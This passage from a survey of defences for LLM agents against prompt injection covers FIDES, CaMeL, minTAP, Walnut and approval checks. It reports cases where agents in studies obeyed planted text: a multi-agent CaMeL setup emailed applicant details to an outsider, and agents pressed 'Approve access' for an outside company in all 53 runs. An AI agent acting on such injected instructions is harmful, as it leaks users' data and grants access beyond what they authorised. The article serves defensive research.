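With labels alone, an agent could do very little after opening one email from a stranger, because everything it did next would count as untrusted. FIDES gets round this by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the steps. Suppose the user asks for a summary of her three newest emails, sent to a colleague on Slack:

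1. The agent fetches the emails, but the main model receives only placeholders for them.
2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarize whatever is behind the placeholders.
3. The summary goes behind another placeholder, and the main model tells the Slack tool to send it to the colleague.

An instruction planted in an email could spoil the summary, but it can't make the main model call another tool, because the main model never reads it. If the main model needs information to choose its next step, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, it can request a yes-or-no answer. That answer leaves an attacker little room for instructions, so a policy can allow the main model to read it.

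Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. Attackers reached their goals 152 times against a simple agent with no policies, and never against FIDES with policies. AgentDojo counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers discounted them after inspecting them. They also did not count attacks that the policies allowed, or attacks that only changed the text of a message without changing the agent's steps, so the zero means only that no attack broke the policies.

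The security came at a considerable price. These are the shares of ordinary tasks that agents using the model GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Kind of task | Simple agent, no policies | Simple agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

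The paper's finding that FIDES completes 8% more tasks is relative to a basic agent under the same policies. On average, FIDES completes about 50% of tasks, compared with about 84% for an agent without policies. A stronger model, o1, used the placeholders better and raised FIDES's lead over the basic agent with policies to 16 percentage points.

Performance dropped on banking tasks partly because about 44% of them require the agent to choose its steps based on what it reads, compared with 5% of office tasks. Many of these tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker wants. Costa and colleagues regard most of these failures as intended.

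The policies also have to cover every way data can leak. By default, FIDES checks tool calls and treats answers to the user as harmless. The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked data through an image in an answer, so a developer who kept this default would leave the same gap. Costa and colleagues note that the policy program can check answers too.

### CaMeL fixes the steps in advance

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) also uses two models, but it sets the steps before the agent reads any outside text. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the main model writes the whole task as a program, using only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. The program calls the second model to extract information from emails and web pages. An email can affect which of the program's branches runs, but it can't add a step.

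This gives an agent something close to the fixed chain of a rule. CaMeL runs its plan as written, whereas most attacks in tests have succeeded against agents that write a plan but can depart from it. CaMeL also tracks data in more detail than FIDES. According to *SPA* (2026), FIDES keeps one pair of labels for everything the main model has seen, while CaMeL records the origin and permitted recipients of each value.

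Sources differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that it stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites the original papers on CaMeL and FIDES for a loss of up to 30% in completed tasks. The loss depends on the tasks, since a program written in advance can't easily handle an instruction like "read this file and do what it says".

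CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants' details and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the details to an outsider as well. The first two agents handled the database text as untrusted data. But the main agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treats such requests as coming from its user. The third agent added an email step to its program and sent the details to the outsider.

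The fix was to send instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. In the larger test, which used five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own copy of CaMeL, and 0.0% with the fix. Separate copies stopped nearly all the attacks in this test, but an attacker who knew about the weakness could target it.

### Would tracking stop the forged bill?

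For the task "pay the electricity bill that came by email if it is under $150", CaMeL might write a program that finds the bill, uses the second model to extract the amount and the account number, and pays the bill if the amount is under $150. If a stranger's email contained the instruction "also forward the user's bank statements", the instruction would have no effect, because the program has no step for forwarding anything.

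A forged bill doesn't need an extra step, though. The program would read the stranger's account number and send the money there.

A policy could prevent it by refusing any payment whose account number came from an untrusted email. But the policy would also block the genuine bill, which, like the forged one, arrives in an email from outside. Like signed evidence, the labels show where the account number came from but not whether it is correct.

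Prompt Flow Integrity, a system by Kim and colleagues, guards against this kind of case by replacing untrusted data with an identifier, much as FIDES does, and asking the user to authorize risky uses of the data. On AgentDojo, it completed 55.67% of tasks while resisting attacks, compared with 27.84% for an ordinary agent. It reduced successful attacks to zero, but the payment still goes ahead if the user approves the stranger's account number.

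Better labels would help more. Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can verify a sender's address. A policy could then trust account numbers only in emails verified as coming from the electricity company's domain. It would reject a bill from a look-alike address, unless someone had added that address to the trusted list, but it would accept one from an employee's hijacked mailbox.

Taking the account number from the user's saved payees would avoid the problem, and the policy could then let the email supply only the amount.

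### Can the cost come down?

A label normally only gets stricter, so the longer a system works, the more of its data counts as sensitive or untrusted. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this "label creep" in groups of agents that passed data to each other. It spread more slowly when agents could communicate directly and when only a few had the sensitive tools. But even with an ideal arrangement of agents, sensitive labels spread to other steps of the task. The simulation didn't use a language model, so it can't show how many real tasks would fail. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need safe ways to relax labels.

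A tracking system can work out which inputs affected a tool call and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) does this, and under a strict policy it let through none of 34 attack calls. That is a small sample, and a wrong guess about which inputs affected the call could remove the label needed to block an attack.

Another approach is to give the agent a permitted way to continue after a refusal. *APPA* (2026) reports that agents using its version of this approach completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs.

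Kolluri and colleagues instead told the agent about the labels and policies so it could take them into account when planning. Their system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES. With o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. On a set of simple web tasks, such as posting a comment or upvoting a post, Prudentia blocked every attack, needed no approvals, and did at least as well as an ordinary agent. Where the ordinary agent did worse, it was probably because the planted instructions confused it. Those tasks suited the method because the agent never had to read the untrusted text to know what to do.

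Tracking also slows agents down, though the delay would hardly matter to someone paying a bill. *Flowsh* (2026), which adds tracking to the command line that agents use, increased running times by 25% on one set of tasks and 34% on another.

Developers are only starting to use these methods. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems as of April 2026 and found none that let users mark which data to trust. In May, Microsoft (2026) added FIDES as an experimental feature to its software kit for building agents. With such a kit, developers can set the labels themselves, which seems more realistic than expecting users to do it.

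### Giving an automation platform less data

Data that a platform or agent never receives can't leak from it. Many IFTTT rules use only a few of the fields that a service sends. For example, a rule that saves the first link in each tweet the user likes also receives the tweet's text, its author and the time. Chen and colleagues built minTAP to remove the fields a rule doesn't need:

1. The user creates her rule in a trusted program on her own device. The program analyses the rule, including any filter code, to find which fields it uses.
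2. It stores the result on the platform as one of the rule's settings, protected so that the platform can't change it unnoticed.
3. When the platform asks a service for data, it passes this setting along. The service replaces every unneeded field with a blank or another default value before it replies.

For the rule that posts a bank's emails to Slack between 9 am and 5 pm, the platform would get the sender and subject but not the body. Outside those hours it would get nothing useful, because the filter code would skip the message.

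minTAP removed a median of four sensitive fields per rule when tested on 34,419 real IFTTT rules that handled sensitive data. Of the 376 pieces of filter code in these rules, 84% could skip the action, and in those cases minTAP removed a median of five sensitive fields. minTAP required no changes to IFTTT, but each service that supplied data had to update the software that connects it to IFTTT.

The platform still receives whatever data the rule uses, such as the bill itself for the rule that saves electricity bills. minTAP also isn't designed to stop a dishonest platform from changing or dropping the rule's action.

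### Computing on data the platform can't read

*Walnut* (Schoettler, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) hides even the data that a rule needs from the platform. It divides the platform between two servers run by different companies, such as Microsoft and IBM. The service that supplies the data splits each secret into two strings that look random on their own and sends one to each server. Each server does its part of the work, and only the service that performs the action can combine the results.

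This is practical because most rules are very simple. A rule might turn "6 hrs" from a fitness tracker into the calendar reminder "Slept 6 hrs. Sleep early." The servers only have to insert a secret string into a template. Running the rule reveals to them which fields it uses and roughly where each one goes, but not what the fields contain. The data stays secret even if an attacker breaks into one company's server.

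Schoettler and colleagues also wanted to stop the servers from producing false results. Walnut repeats the work on protected hardware from three manufacturers, and the receiving service can detect a wrong result as long as one of the three is sound.

Typical rules, which made up 98% of the 50 most popular IFTTT rules, needed 3.6 times as much computing and 4.3 times as much network traffic as they would on an ordinary platform. The others needed a general method for computing on secret data, which took 54 times the computing and 1,883 times the traffic. Another design, eTAP, uses a related method that lets a single platform run a rule without seeing the data or the result.

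### What survives when a model has to read?

Walnut's approach looks impractical for agents because its general method already needed a great deal of computation for small programs, and a language model does billions of calculations for every word it writes. Running a model on protected hardware could hide the user's email from the company that owns the computers, but it wouldn't prevent prompt injection, because the model would still read the stranger's text.

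minTAP faces a different problem. It can analyse a rule because the rule is a program, but the task "pay the electricity bill" doesn't say which fields it needs. The agent may find the amount in the email, in an attachment or on a web page, and it can't know which until it looks.

Part of the idea could still work. CaMeL turns the task into a program, and a tool like minTAP could in principle analyse that program. It might find that the task needs only the emails from one sender. The email service could then withhold everything else, including login codes and password-reset links. The second model would still need the full text of the bill, because nobody can say in advance which sentence contains the account number.

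This suits tasks where the user can name the source. It would help less with a request such as "find out why I've been spending more this year", which gives the agent a reason to read almost everything.

The placeholders in FIDES and CaMeL hide an email from the model that chooses the steps. Unlike minTAP, they don't limit what the agent's provider receives, so someone who broke into the provider's servers could still read the email.

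### When the agent presses "Approve"

Consent screens are designed for the account owner to press the button, but an agent that works in her browser can press it for her. On automation platforms, users gave consent themselves, although they often had to accept all the requested permissions or none.

Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested whether text on a web page could get an agent to do this. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 and visited copies of websites on Hossen's own computer. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about exporting billing records. A two-sentence note on that page said the export was blocked until someone cleared an access review, and told the reader to choose the default positive option. A link led to another site, where the agent pressed "Approve access" for an outside company.

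The agents approved the access in all 53 runs of this scenario. In a second scenario, the user asked the agent to finish any pending setup tasks, and a note on the page gave an outside address where the service should send billing events. The agents registered the address in all 20 runs. When Hossen replaced the notes with harmless ones, no agent approved the access or registered the address in 92 runs.

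Telling the model not to do this helped only a little. Hossen told Claude Haiku 4.5 that web pages were untrusted and that only the user's task could authorize access, but it still approved the access in seven of ten runs. With the same instruction, it approved the access in only one of ten runs on another version of the pages, which labelled the planted note as untrusted in the underlying code and used more familiar permission wording. Testing on pages like those could make the instruction look much more effective than it is.

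A check at the service worked far better. Before the agent started, the service received a list of what the task allowed, including the specific company and account. The agents tried to get the unauthorized access in all 70 attack runs, and sent 103 requests because some tried again after a refusal. The service rejected all 103 and accepted all 73 requests that the user's task had named.

The list has to be specific. In another test, the user authorized access to one account, but the page asked for access to another with a similar name. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs, and the service blocked each attempt because the list named the account as well as the company. GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch and didn't try to approve the wrong account in any of eight runs.

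These rates apply to direct notes in plain view. When Hossen used a vaguer note in small print, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the access in four of ten runs, and an older OpenAI model in none. The test sites also didn't ask anyone to log in again before approving. Hossen supplied a correct list each time. A real service would need to get one from the user through a channel that the web pages the agent visits couldn't influence. PAuth tries to produce such limits from the user's own words.

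The refusals didn't remove all of the danger. In 49 of the 53 blocked runs of the first scenario, the agent told the user in its final answer that approving the access review was a next step. A user who trusted her agent might then approve it herself, and the service would have no reason to refuse.

### Approving more than the screen shows

A person can read an approval request carefully and still not know what approving it will do. Programmers often let coding agents run the command "npm run build", which starts whatever build script a project contains. The command looks the same whether the script only rearranges files or downloads something from the internet.

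*Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared 111 approval records with what happened when the commands ran. It looked for six kinds of effect, including changing files and using the network. In 40 cases, the record left out at least one kind. Taking into account what such commands generally do reduced this to 17. Reading the project's own scripts and settings, which were available before the approval, reduced it to 13.

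Only 11 of the 111 cases came from real public projects. The other 100 were test cases, so 40 out of 111 isn't an estimate of how often this happens in practice. In ten of the 11 real cases, the record left something out, but the project's files explained all the missing effects. Most of the missing effects were ordinary, and a person who typed the same command would have set off the same effects. None of the 40 cases had complete evidence linking a particular approval to exactly what ran.

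They then tried predicting the effects and adding them to the record before the approval. Across 17 new cases, missing effects fell from ten to three. But the policy that used these predictions required another approval in 17 of 18 cases, including nine where the command had only its usual effects. A stricter rule for when to require another approval reduced this to seven of 18 cases, but it missed two of the seven cases where the command alone had left out an effect.

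On automation platforms, a tool such as iRuler could look for hidden links between rules in advance because the set of rules was fixed. An agent's command can run a script that someone recently changed, so the check has to happen just before the command runs and on the version of the script that will run.

### Do people read what they approve?

Of the 21 agent systems that Wang, Li and Tian examined, 15 asked the user for approval while the agent worked. They say that a single request to reorganize part of a program can produce dozens of prompts in Claude Code, one for each file change or command. Users can choose "always allow" to stop the interruptions, but each time they do, they expand the agent's permissions for later work, and they seldom reduce them again.

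To show that people stop paying attention, they cite earlier research in which users clicked through more than 90% of browser warnings about a site's security certificate. This is weak evidence about agents' prompts. A browser warning interrupts someone who wants to see a page, while an agent's prompt concerns a job the user has just asked for. People can also read a warning and decide to continue, so a high click-through rate doesn't show how many didn't read it.

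A high approval rate for agents would be hard to interpret for the same reason, since most of what an agent asks to do is probably fine. A better test would mix a few harmful requests into a long series of ordinary ones and count how many the user caught. The result would also matter for the other defences that rely on the user's judgement. Kolluri and colleagues report that no attack succeeds against their system, but they assume that users would notice and refuse any harmful call they were asked to approve.

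Wang, Li and Tian argue that people have to stay involved because only the user knows what she wants. They point out that companies have widely adopted approvals, while none of the 21 systems uses a model to judge whether each action fits the user's intent. This shows that approvals are easy to add and that companies don't yet trust the alternative, but not that approvals catch attacks.

### Approvals that are rare, specific and out of the agent's reach

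The failures so far come from approvals that were frequent, vague or within the agent's control, and none of these is unavoidable.

Tracking data can reduce the number of approvals an agent needs. In Kolluri and colleagues' tests with o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. FIDES needed about 19, because it asked only when the labels didn't already show that the action was safe. This saves the user from checking for attacks, but the user still has to check for honest mistakes. If the agent misread the user's request and everything it had read was trusted, FIDES wouldn't ask for approval.

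Prudentia also lets the user approve a source instead of each action. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, she can approve the email once, and the agent can then do all ten. This is convenient, and she sees the text that will guide the agent. But a mistake does more harm, because approving a forged email makes every instruction in it trusted. Letting such an approval cover payments would therefore be unwise.

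A request to approve a payment should name the amount and the account. It should come from the bank, not the agent, because an agent that has read a stranger's email may repeat the stranger's explanation. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that approval screens show where the information came from, which an attacker can't change by rewriting the email.

The agent must also be unable to answer the request. Hossen's experiment shows that a button in a browser the agent controls offers no protection. The bank could instead send the request to the user's phone and require a fingerprint, provided the agent can't operate the phone.

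For regular bills, the bank could ask the user only when an agent tries to pay a new account. She would approve the electricity company once, and later bills within her limit would go through without a prompt. If a forged bill then arrived with a different account number, she would get her first approval request in months. The bank could add that she already has the electricity company saved under another number, a mismatch the stranger would try to explain away in the email.
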